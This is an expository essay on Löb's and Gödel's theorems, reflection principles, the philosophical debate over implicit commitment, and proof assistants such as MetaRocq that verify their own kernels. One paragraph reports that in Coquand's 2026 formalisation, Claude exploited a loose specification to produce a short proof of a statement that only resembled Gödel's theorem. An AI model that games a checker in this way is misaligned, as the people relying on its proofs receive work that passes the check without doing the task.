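# Reasoning systems that assume their own soundness: what the assumption buys and what it risks

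## Why a system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are right

In mathematical logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. Some computer programs only search for such proofs or check them. Researchers have also studied programs that may act only after proving that the action meets some standard. Either kind of program may need to assume that whatever it proves is true. For example, it needs this assumption to approve a copy of itself, or to rely on a proof that can be shown to exist but that it has not checked.

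Theorems by Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) show that no consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic can prove in general that its own proofs are right, though anybody who uses a theory seems to have accepted that they are. Whoever builds a program that relies on this premise has to assume it, weaken it or replace it. The drawbacks of each choice depend on details that summaries tend to drop, so the theorems' proofs are worth going through.

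### Proofs as numbers

The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and equality, along with the usual logical vocabulary. Seven axioms cover the basics, such as x + 0 = x. Infinitely many more allow proof by induction, one for each formula, and a mechanical procedure can recognise them. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. "PA proves A" means that such a list ending in A exists, whether or not anyone has written it down.

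PA's formulas are only about numbers, so Gödel assigned each formula a number. Any mechanical scheme will do. Sider's lecture handout *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives each symbol a number (1 for the symbol 0, 5 for the equals sign), then codes a string by using those numbers as the exponents of successive primes and multiplying the results. The formula 0=0 becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹, which is 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so a machine can turn 2430 back into 0=0. Proofs are lists of formulas and get numbers in much the same way.

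Checking whether the number g codes a proof of A is now a long but finite calculation. PA is strong enough to carry out every such calculation, so it can always prove whether or not a given g codes a proof of A. The provability statement, □A, is the arithmetical sentence "there is a number g that codes a proof of A". When more than one theory is under discussion, a subscript names the theory, as in □_T A. Since □A is only an existence claim, a search through the numbers for a proof of A ends if there is one and otherwise goes on forever.

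### Consistent is less than sound

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, which we can represent as 0=1. We can therefore express the consistency of a theory T as a single sentence of arithmetic, ¬□_T(0=1), abbreviated Con(T). A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, because 0=1 is false, but a consistent theory can still prove other false sentences.

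Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent", or ¬Con(PA), to PA gives a theory N. If PA is consistent, as practically everyone believes, then so is N. If N proved a contradiction, PA alone would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem (stated below) rules out. But N is not sound, because its extra axiom means that some number codes a PA proof of 0=1, and there is no such number.

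Yan Sheng points out on a mathematics blog that N also proves its own inconsistency, because every proof in PA is also a proof in N, and PA itself can prove this. N therefore has the theorem "some number codes a proof of 0=1". Yet for each particular number, N also proves that the number does not code such a proof, because the calculation comes out that way. No contradiction follows, because a finite proof cannot check all the numbers one by one.

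Logicians explain this with non-standard models, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain, after the ordinary numbers, extra elements that no numeral names. One of these elements can have the property "codes a proof of 0=1" even though no actual proof exists.

N is consistent, so Con(N) is true, but N proves ¬Con(N). A machine that reasoned in N would never contradict itself, so a supervisor who watched only for contradictions would never catch this error. Adding the true statement Con(N) to N would make it inconsistent, but adding the false statement ¬Con(N) would not, as a post on the blog of Oxford University Press (2016) shows for the general case.

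### Gödel's second theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T does not prove its own consistency, Con(T), if T contains PA and a machine can recognise T's axioms. The theorem doesn't need all of PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* puts the threshold for the standard proofs at roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker.

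A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* grants this but gives another reason the theorem matters: if T cannot prove Con(T), no weaker theory can either, which ended the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of using weak theories to secure strong ones. The theorem more directly affects a program that needs its own consistency as a step in its reasoning, and not as reassurance, because the program cannot prove that step.

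And the step it needs is usually soundness. Here there is a complication, because soundness does not fit into one sentence of T. "Everything T proves is true" needs a definition of truth for all the sentences of T's own language, and Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth excludes one. So logicians write soundness as a list, the soundness schema, with one entry for each sentence A:

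□A → A

The claim that a theory T is sound can be written as a list of sentences of the form □A → A ("if A is provable in T, then A"), one for each sentence A. The entry for 0=1 is □(0=1) → 0=1. Since T refutes 0=1, that entry is equivalent to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove it if T is consistent. Löb's theorem covers the whole list by showing that T proves □A → A only when T proves A itself.

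### Löb's theorem, line by line

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, which is true and unprovable, but Henkin's could apparently be either provable or unprovable. Löb showed three years later that it is provable. The general result is named after him, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited that result to the paper's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

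**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The proof uses only three facts about □.

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof of A has some number, and T can do the calculation which confirms that this number codes a proof of A.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Put a proof of A → B and a proof of A end to end, add B as a last line, and the result is a proof of B.
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is D1 again, carried out inside T. It is the laborious one, about a dozen pages of detail when written out.

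The argument also uses the fixed-point lemma, which supplies sentences that refer to themselves. For any formula F(x), the lemma gives a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if F holds of the number of D". To construct D, let s(n) be the number of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in formula number n with the numeral for n. Computing s is mechanical, so arithmetic can express F(s(x)) as a formula, which has its own number, h. Replacing x with the numeral for h gives D, the sentence F(s(h)), and s(h) is the number of D.

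Suppose that T proves □A → A. Applying the lemma to "if the sentence with number x is provable, then A" gives a sentence L. Each line below is a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. L → (□L → A), which is half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → A)), by D1, because line 2 is a theorem.
4. □L → □(□L → A), by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □A), by D2 again, on the right-hand side.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
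7. □L → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A, the assumption.
9. □L → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, because line 1 makes L equivalent to line 9.
11. □L, by D1, because line 10 is a theorem.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any A, true or false. Only line 8 uses the assumption. It is reasonable to find the argument suspicious, since it closely follows Curry's paradox, in which "if this sentence is true, then A" seems to prove any A. This is a serious problem for ordinary language. Arithmetic avoids it because it can define provability but not truth, and with provability the argument stops at line 7 unless line 8 is added.

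The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If T proves A, then it proves B → A for every statement B, including □A. Together, the two directions show that T proves the instance □A → A of the soundness schema exactly when it already proves A, which makes the instance unnecessary.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0=1. If T proves its own consistency, Con(T), then it proves □(0=1) → 0=1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0=1 and is inconsistent.

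T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□A → A) → □A. This sentence, D2 and the rule form of D1 together make up a small system called provability logic. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that this system proves every general law of this kind that PA can prove about its own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*).

All this depends on how □ is defined, not just on which sentences it picks out. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of A only if no proof of ¬A has a smaller number. If T is consistent, the variant picks out exactly the same sentences as □. Yet T proves its own "consistency" when the variant replaces □, because the variant violates the conditions above and makes the claim nearly empty.

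*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes a practical case of the same problem. Coquand had the language model Claude write a machine-checked proof of the second theorem for a weak arithmetic, and the finished development runs to about 50,000 lines. In an early version, the specification required the function that enumerated the theorems to list every theorem but did not rule out listing non-theorems as well. Claude then produced a very short proof of a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but had little to do with it. Every step was correct, but the formula for provability had the wrong meaning, and proof checkers do not check what a formula means.

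### Adding what cannot be proved

If T cannot prove the soundness schema, the obvious remedy is to add the schema as axioms, but this requires specifying which theory's soundness it asserts.

Suppose first that the new theory contains the schema for its own provability. Let U have the axioms of PA together with every sentence □_U A → A, where □_U means provability from all of U's axioms, including these new ones. This definition is circular, but the construction behind the fixed-point lemma makes it legitimate. A machine can recognise U's axioms, and D1 to D3 hold for U as they do for PA. Since U proves □_U A → A for every A, Löb's theorem implies that U proves every A, including 0=1. None of U's axioms looks foolish by itself, and a person who reasoned in U would be inclined to say each of them about U. Yet adding the full schema makes the theory inconsistent, whatever axioms it started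 from.

The alternative is to add the schema for the *old* theory. Let T₁ be T together with every sentence □_T A → A. T is then the object theory, and T₁ is the meta-theory used to reason about it. If T is sound, every added sentence is true, so T₁ is also sound. T₁ proves Con(T), which T could not. But T₁ cannot prove in general that its own proofs, which may use the new axioms, are right, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ just as it did to T. Logicians have studied how far this step can be repeated, but each new theory still lacks the schema for its own proofs.

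The effect of adding a soundness schema for T depends on whether T is sound. N, the theory with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves both □_N(0=1) and the negation of 0=1. It therefore refutes □_N(0=1) → 0=1, which is an instance of its own soundness schema, so adding the schema to N makes the theory inconsistent. Adding PA's schema to PA does no such harm, although PA and N are both consistent. Anyone who adds the schema for a theory is therefore relying on that theory's soundness, and evidence that the theory is consistent is not enough to justify this.

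### Following a rule and asserting it

A theorem prover can still follow the rule "on finding a proof of A, assert A", as theorem provers do. Löb's theorem concerns the statement that the rule is always right, which differs from following the rule more than it may seem.

PA comes quite close to proving the statement. For any particular number t and sentence A, PA proves "if t codes a proof of A, then A". If t does code a proof of A, then PA proves A, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA can refute the "if" part by calculation. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection and traces the suggestion that PA proves it to Gödel in 1938. PA does not always prove the conditional with the number left open, "if *some* number codes a proof of A, then A". A program that has a proof of A can therefore conclude A, but one that knows only that a proof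 exists cannot in general do so by PA's own means until it finds one.

Another rule lies between the two and allows a system that has proved □A to assert A. This rule is safe for PA and adds no theorems, because PA is sound, so when it proves that a proof of A exists, one does. The same rule makes N inconsistent, because N proves □_N(0=1) and the rule then delivers 0=1. The rule therefore needs more than consistency but less than full soundness, since it is enough that the theory never proves a false claim that some proof exists.

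Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives what is probably the best intuitive explanation of why the rule is acceptable for PA when the general statement cannot be proved, although the paper uses an informal notion of provability. Someone who has proved that A is provable is entitled to conclude A. But taking "if A is provable, then A" as a premise affirms that all proofs are valid, including proofs that use this very premise. Lines 8 to 12 of Löb's argument show this circularity. The assumption at line 8 helps to prove L, and the argument then applies line 9, which also depends on that assumption, to the fact that L is provable.

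### Each instance, without the general claim

The gap shows up most sharply in the case of consistency itself. Write C(g) for "g does not code a proof of 0=1", where the proofs are proofs in PA. PA proves this:

for each number g, □C(g).

Weaver credits the argument to Solomon Feferman (1962). If g does not code a proof of 0=1, a finite calculation confirms this, and the record of the calculation is a proof of C(g). If g does code such a proof, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(g). So C(g) is provable for every g, and PA can carry out all of this reasoning.

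But although PA proves that every instance is provable, it cannot prove "for each number g, C(g)", because that is Con(PA). The second half of the argument counts a proof in an inconsistent theory as a proof. This feels like cheating, but it is correct by the definition of □, and it is also why provability without soundness does not establish truth. If PA could infer C(g) from □C(g) for all g at once, it would prove Con(PA). That inference is soundness applied to one family of very simple sentences, and PA cannot justify it even for these.

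Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, draws a different conclusion. A proof is a finite object, so its code is an ordinary number, but the quantifier in Con(PA) also ranges over the extra elements of non-standard models, which code no real proof. On this view, the series C(0), C(1), C(2), ... faithfully expresses "PA is consistent". PA proves every member of the series, so adding them all as axioms lets PA prove nothing new. The 2026 paper offers what it calls a selector proof of the whole series, which consists of a procedure that computes a PA proof of C(n) for each n and a single PA proof that the procedure always succeeds. Artemov concludes that a theory can prove its own consistency after all, and that this removes the supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI.

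The mathematics does not conflict with Gödel's, as Artemov stresses, and it is fair to debate what Con(PA) expresses. But the conclusion about self-verification looks too strong. The case argument just given already yields a selector proof. Given g, one runs the check and then writes out either the calculation or a derivation of C(g) from the contradiction. This works equally well for N and for inconsistent theories. Artemov anticipates the worry about inconsistent theories and answers that a selector proof must formalise an informal argument that is convincing in its own right. Artemov's argument for PA, which relies on definitions of truth for formulas of limited complexity, is more serious than the case split. But if the informal argument is what makes the proof convincing, a machine inspecting only the formal object could not tell a good selector proof from an empty one.

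A program that has learned that a proof of A exists, but has not proved A itself, still needs □A → A to act on A. Löb's theorem applies to that sentence regardless of how "consistent" is interpreted, so giving Con(PA) a different name would not help the program either.

So any system that relies on its own soundness, or on some substitute for it, assumes something it cannot prove. The questions are then what exactly it assumes, what the assumption lets it do, and how an error would show. An error may never show. N, for example, would never produce a contradiction, and anyone looking for the proof of 0=1 that exists according to N would search forever.

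## Arithmetic extended by the assumption that it is sound

Someone who accepts PA and believes that whatever PA proves is true can write that belief down in the language of arithmetic and add it to the axioms. The resulting theory proves statements about whole numbers that PA cannot prove. How many more it proves depends on how the belief is worded. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether anyone is entitled to add it.

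### Three wordings of the belief

The weakest wording is the single sentence Con(PA). The soundness schema, □A → A for each sentence A, is stronger, and logicians call it local reflection. Uniform reflection is stronger again. It has one entry for each formula A(x) with a free variable:

for every number x, □A(x) → A(x)

Here □A(x) means that PA proves the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into A.

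The difference between local and uniform reflection is important for proving general statements. Suppose PA proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, each by its own proof. Local reflection has a separate entry for each of these sentences, and a finite proof can use only finitely many entries, so they are not enough to prove "for every x, A(x)". A single entry of uniform reflection covers all the numbers together.

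Local reflection is rather weak. A sentence is Π₁ if it has the form "every number has property P", where a machine can check P for any given number. Con(PA) and Fermat's last theorem are examples. If PA proves A, it also proves the instance □A → A. If PA does not prove A, then ¬□A ("no number codes a proof of A") is a true Π₁ sentence, and it implies □A → A by making the "if" part false. So anything PA can prove with local reflection, it can also prove with true Π₁ sentences as added axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* shows that this remains so however many times local reflection is added.

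For this reason, let T+1 be T together with uniform reflection for T. It is stronger than T₁, which added only local reflection. T+2 adds uniform reflection for T+1, and so on. T+ω has the axioms of all the theories T+1, T+2, T+3, … As with T₁, each theory in the series is sound if T is, and none proves reflection for itself.

### Goodstein sequences

In 1944 the logician Reuben Goodstein described a kind of number sequence that shows what PA+1 can do. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written that way too. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and carry on until the sequence reaches 0. Starting from 3, it runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

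| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The terms keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence does reach 0 after 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

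The last column shows why it must. Its entries are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the others comes ω, then ω+1, and much later ω², ω^ω, and towers such as ω^(ω^ω). Logicians write ε₀ for the first ordinal above all these towers. Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 always lowers it. A descending sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so every Goodstein sequence ends.

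Let G(x) be the formula "the Goodstein sequence starting from x ends". PA proves G(3) with a proof that lists the sequence's six terms. It also proves G(4), and that proof can be shorter than the sequence. Gerhard Gentzen showed that for each fixed tower of ω's, PA proves that no sequence of ordinals below the tower descends forever. The Goodstein sequence from any number, including 4, starts below such a tower.

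Gentzen's proofs follow a recipe, and PA can verify that the recipe works for every tower. So PA proves

for every number x, □G(x).

(PA could not get this result from the fact that one can always run the sequence and see, because that assumes the run finishes.) But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every number x, G(x)". PA+1 proves it in one line, because it has the axiom "for every x, □G(x) → G(x)".

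Nicolai and Piazza (2018) give the same argument for the ordinals themselves in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*. PA proves that it can prove induction up to each tower, and uniform reflection turns this into induction up to ε₀. The converse also holds, so over PA, assuming soundness in the form of uniform reflection is equivalent to assuming induction up to ε₀.

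Local reflection cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, however many times it is repeated. Even with every true Π₁ sentence added, PA does not prove the theorem, because the length of Goodstein sequences outgrows every function that this larger theory can prove is defined for all inputs.

The step from "each case is provable" to "every case holds" is only as reliable as the theory that supplies the proofs. N, which has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, also proves that each instance of its own consistency is provable in N. The same step would yield Con(N), which N refutes.

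### Going on past ω

T+(ω+1) follows T+ω and adds uniform reflection for T+ω. The series can continue through larger ordinals, but a machine must be able to recognise the axioms at each stage, so each infinite stage needs a program that lists the stages before it. That program becomes part of the formula for "provable at this stage". Even if two programs list the same theories, PA can prove different things about the two formulas.

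Alan Turing began the study of such series in 1939 with *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He proved that for every true Π₁ sentence, there is a version of stage ω+1 that proves it. This result, which seems to get around Gödel's theorem, holds even if each stage adds only the consistency of the stages before it.

Fermat's last theorem can serve as the Π₁ sentence. A program searches the numbers for a counterexample. As long as it finds none, it lists the ordinary stages T, T+1, T+2 and so on. If it finds one, it lists from then on the stage that comes after everything on this same list. L is the union of all the theories listed. If there were a counterexample, L would contain a theory that proves Con(L), so L would prove its own consistency and would be inconsistent. Hence if L is consistent, there is no counterexample. PA proves this implication, and the stage after L proves Con(L), so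 that stage proves Fermat's last theorem. Since the theorem is true, the program lists only the ordinary stages, and L is a version of T+ω.

This proof does not need the infinitely many stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strange description of PA would also suffice. Under one such description, a sentence is an axiom if it is one of PA's axioms, or if it is 0=1 and Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample. Because the theorem is true, this describes exactly PA's axioms. The statement that the theory so described is consistent then implies the theorem, but nobody could know that the description fits PA without first knowing the theorem.

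Turing saw this and called the completeness result "of no value", since choosing the program amounts to assuming the theorem. A wrong choice can make the theory inconsistent. If Fermat's last theorem had been false, for example, the same construction would have produced an inconsistent theory that still "proved" it.

Turing also conjectured that stages of this kind could reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this fails for local reflection but holds for uniform reflection. His proof is notoriously hard. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, found a shorter one that makes it clearer where the method relies on the truth of the sentence being proved. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a program that computes an ordering of numbers. The ordering has no infinite descent exactly when φ is true. PA plus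 induction along the ordering proves φ, and uniform reflection repeated along the ordering, and for one more step, proves the induction. To use the method to establish φ, someone must therefore already know that the ordering has no infinite descent, which amounts to knowing φ.

The orderings can be surprisingly short. Feferman's bound on their length was ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that ω+1 is enough for any true sentence with up to three alternating blocks of quantifiers ("for every x there is a y such that for every z ..."), and ω²+1 for up to five. They call the existence of such a bound a negative result, because it means that the length of the series does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove, since all the difficulty is in the choice of program.

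A single path through the ordinals, fixed in advance, can reach every arithmetical truth, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves. Other paths run through all the ordinals that programs can describe and still miss some true Π₁ sentences, as Torkel Franzén noted in a mailing-list post, *Consistency of formal systems*.

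Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, says that without a clear rationale for choosing the representation, the idea becomes problematic for its intended use. Later work added an autonomy condition, under which one may move to a stage only after recognising that its program is a good one. If that recognition must be a proof at an earlier stage, a machine can follow the procedure and list everything the procedure proves, so Gödel's theorem applies to that list.

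Turing's aim was more modest than completeness. He held that mathematical reasoning combines intuition (judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning) with ingenuity in arranging the steps. No formal system can do without intuition, but a good one might show exactly where it is used. In these series, intuition is needed to judge that a program really describes an ordinal, and all the other steps are mechanical.

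### Does accepting PA commit one to its soundness?

Even the first step, from PA to PA+1, needs justification. The textbook argument is that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is true. This argument needs a notion of truth for all arithmetical sentences, which PA cannot define, and induction for formulas that contain this notion. A theory with both is stronger than PA, so the argument does not justify the step for someone who accepts only PA.

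Feferman thought that someone who accepts a theory's axioms already has grounds to accept a reflection principle for it, which he described as expressing "a certain trust" in those axioms. Philosophers now call this the implicit commitment thesis, the view that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to statements of its soundness that the theory does not prove.

Walter Dean objected in 2015 that accepting a theory cannot require accepting uniform reflection for it, because some coherent positions in the philosophy of mathematics rule this out. Nicolai and Piazza set out the two main cases. One is the finitist as William Tait describes the position, who accepts primitive recursive arithmetic because it needs only finite combinatorial reasoning, and who rejects the full induction schema of PA. But uniform reflection brings induction back. Suppose that A(0) holds and that A(n) always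 implies A(n+1). Even a very weak theory can then prove A(1000) in a thousand steps, and can prove that a similar proof exists for every number. Uniform reflection then gives A for every number, which is full induction for A. If accepting a theory meant accepting uniform reflection for it, a finitist would be committed to the induction that finitism rejects.

Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept more. Dean's other case is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly what we can perceive directly from our grasp of the natural numbers. Uniform reflection for PA amounts to induction up to ε₀, which on this view lies outside arithmetic proper.

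Nicolai and Piazza reply by splitting the commitment in two. Everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed "semantic core", which includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true but yields no new arithmetical theorems. Whether one is also committed to reflection depends on one's reasons for accepting the theory. This seems right about the finitist. But it saves the thesis by giving up the general commitment to reflection, which is the part that would matter to anyone who needs □A → A as a premise.

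Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), defend something much closer to Feferman's view. They start from two principles, each of which is harmless alone:

- If a simple procedure turns every proof in theory S into a proof in theory T, and a weak theory of syntax can verify this, then the commitments of T include those of S.
- If the weak theory can verify that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all *axioms* of T, then T carries a commitment to "for every x, A(x)".

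Together, the two principles yield uniform reflection. For any particular number t and sentence A, T proves "if t codes a proof of A, then A", and the weak theory can verify that T proves all these conditionals. Let S be a theory that has them as axioms. By the first principle, the commitments of T include those of S. By the second, those of S include the general statement "for every t, if t codes a proof of A, then A", which is reflection. Łełyk and Nicolai argue that each step preserves justified belief and conclude that no theory is epistemically stable in Dean's sense. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gets the same result for a theory weak enough to suit people who doubt that 2ⁿ exists for every n.

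The strength seems to come from the second principle, because a theory can prove every instance of a claim and still be incompatible with the general claim, as N is. Łełyk and Nicolai accept that people who believe such a theory end up with inconsistent commitments, and do not regard this as a defect. They may be right, but it means that the principle works like an assumption that the theory is not like N in this respect. PA satisfies that assumption but does not prove that it does.

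They also leave the finitist one way to avoid being committed to more than primitive recursive arithmetic proves. Someone who can survey the theory as a whole, with a general notion of what counts as one of its axioms, has that commitment, but someone who only judges each finitist proof as it comes up may not. A proof checker that applies its rules but produces no statement that they are sound is in much the same position as the second person.

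Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, is the bluntest critic of the thesis and suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". On this view, people tacitly assume a theory of truth, use it to construct the textbook soundness argument, and then forget that the argument relied on this extra assumption.

Halbach also gives an example in which repeated reflection leads to inconsistency. The starting theory is PA plus a truth predicate that may apply to sentences containing it, with the natural axioms: a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not, and similarly for "and" and "for every". This theory proves no new arithmetical sentences. Each later theory adds the statement that everything the previous one proves is true. After any finite number of steps, all the arithmetical theorems are still true. But the theory that combines all these steps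 proves every instance of some general claim and also refutes the claim, and one further step makes it inconsistent.

PA carries no such risk, because it is sound. Halbach concedes that the example counts against the thesis only if the starting theory is reasonable to accept, which one could dispute. Still, anyone who had gone a million steps along this series would have seen nothing wrong with its arithmetic.

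### Trust that nobody has earned

Crispin Wright has a different account of why we may rely on premises like these. In 2004, he considered propositions that a whole line of inquiry takes for granted, such as the existence of an external world. He argued that we are entitled to rely on such a proposition without evidence if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure.

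Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, applies this to the consistency of PA. A mathematician who accepts PA without reservation first notices being disposed to believe whatever PA proves, and then realises that a contradiction in PA would undermine the whole enterprise. The mathematician can then rationally either accept PA somewhat less firmly than before or believe that PA is consistent. Someone who keeps full confidence in the axioms will believe that PA is consistent. Finally, the mathematician works out that Con(PA) expresses this belief in arithmetic.

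Horsten holds that the mathematician can thereby come to know a new arithmetical fact without ever having justified it. This goes further than Wright, who grants a right to *trust* the premise but not to believe it. The difference matters if the premise is to serve as an axiom, because using an axiom in a proof means asserting it.

The argument is also limited to consistency, and Horsten does not claim that a similar process leads to uniform reflection. Horsten and Graham Leigh had gone further in 2017, arguing that anyone with a justified belief in a theory is entitled to uniform reflection for it. Łełyk and Nicolai question whether entitlement is the right notion, because they think their two principles supply an ordinary justification.

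Horsten's entitlement also depends on the mathematician already being justified in believing the axioms. Suppose a disciple believes whatever a guru teaches simply because the guru is supposed to be holy. On noticing this reliance, the disciple may well come to believe that the guru is reliable, but is not entitled to that belief. The disciple has gone through the same steps as the mathematician but started from an unjustified belief, and reflecting on that belief does not make it any better justified.

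### A perfect record that proves nothing

Instead of assuming that PA is sound, one could cite its excellent record as evidence, but the usual way of compiling such a record relies on the source being assessed. William Alston called this epistemic circularity in 1986. The argument does not beg the question in the ordinary sense, because the conclusion "this source is reliable" is not among the premises, but one has to trust the source to get the premises. Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable, but this is little help to someone trying to find out whether it is.

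Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in 2000 with a driver who has never tested whether the petrol gauge is accurate. The gauge reads "full", so the driver believes that the tank is full. Comparing this belief with the reading, the driver concludes that the gauge was right this time. After enough repetitions, the driver infers that the gauge is reliable without ever looking in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel aimed the example at the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any view on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

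The same thing can happen in arithmetic. Suppose a program searches for proofs in PA and keeps a log. When it finds a proof of 2+2=4, it asserts that 2+2=4 and records that this theorem of PA is true. After a thousand theorems, the log has a thousand successes and no failures, and the program infers that whatever PA proves is true. A program that worked in N could fill its log in the same way, and it would count the theorem that PA is inconsistent among its successes.

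The arithmetical log has a further flaw that the driver's log does not. It contains only sentences that the program has proved, for which □A → A is already a theorem, and the program needed the general premise for sentences it had not proved.

Testing a theory's theorems by calculation can expose an inconsistent theory, but not a consistent theory that is unsound. Suppose that a theory containing PA proves "every number has property P", and a calculation shows that 57 does not. The calculation is itself a proof in the theory, so the theory is inconsistent. If the theory instead proves "some number has property P" and there is no such number, no finite amount of calculation will reveal the error.

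N becomes inconsistent as soon as one adds reflection for it, but not every unsound theory does. Consider PA plus the axiom that ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, this theory is unsound. Yet one can add uniform reflection for it, then uniform reflection for the result, and so on through every finite stage, without ever reaching a contradiction.

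## Proof assistants verified inside themselves under an assumption

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Users supply definitions, statements and proofs, often with the help of automatic search, and the program accepts a theorem only if every step follows the rules of its logic. People have used Rocq, formerly called Coq, to check the four-colour theorem and to prove that a C compiler translates programs correctly.

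Mistakes in most of a proof assistant do little harm, because only one part, the kernel, determines what counts as a theorem. In the proof assistant HOL Light, the rest of the program must use the kernel to carry out each inference. A faulty search procedure may then fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem. A faulty kernel can, so the kernel belongs to the trusted base of every result checked with the system.

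HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code. Rocq's has about 20,000 lines of OCaml and another 10,000 of C, according to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021), and at least once a year somebody reports a bug that lets it accept a contradiction. Nobody is likely to run into one of these bugs by accident. But a malicious developer could use one to fake a proof in a way that is very hard to detect, as *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) points out.

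The developers would therefore like to prove that their kernels are correct, and a proof assistant is the obvious tool. Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not prevent a system from proving that its own kernel accepts only what the rules allow, which is a claim about a program. They do prevent it from proving that the rules never lead to a contradiction, which is a claim of consistency. In practice the two claims are hard to separate, because a proof that the program works tends to need facts about the rules.

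### Checking a proof by running it

Rocq's logic is a type theory. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, much like a small program. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Many types have constructors, which are the basic ways of building their terms. Every natural number, for instance, is either 0 or the successor of another number. The type False has no constructors, and a contradiction in Rocq is a term of type False. The kernel checks a proof by determining whether the term has the type its author stated.

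Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when two types are the same. A list of length 2+2 should also count as a list of length 4, so the kernel computes both expressions and compares the results. Types that agree after computation are called convertible. Types can contain user-defined functions, which the kernel has to run, so a function that never finished would keep the kernel running forever.

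In the MetaCoq project (now MetaRocq), Sozeau and colleagues defined the rules of this type theory inside Coq. They wrote a type checker as a Coq function and proved that whenever it accepts a term as having a type, the rules give the term that type. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues proved the converse, that the checker accepts every term the rules allow, in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2024). During this work they found that Coq's official checker lacked this property, and the developers corrected it in version 8.14.

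The verified checker leaves out the real kernel's module system, template polymorphism (an older mechanism for reusing definitions), and eta-conversion (a rule that treats a function f as equal to the function that takes x to f(x)).

### The postulate that every computation ends

Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it is guaranteed to finish, and this includes the functions in the verified type checker. The checker compares types by computing until nothing is left to compute, so the comparison finishes only if those computations do. The project therefore assumes, as an axiom called strong normalisation, that no computation on a well-typed term goes on forever. Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025) note in *MetaRocq* that the type checker uses this axiom only to show that the comparison of types finishes.

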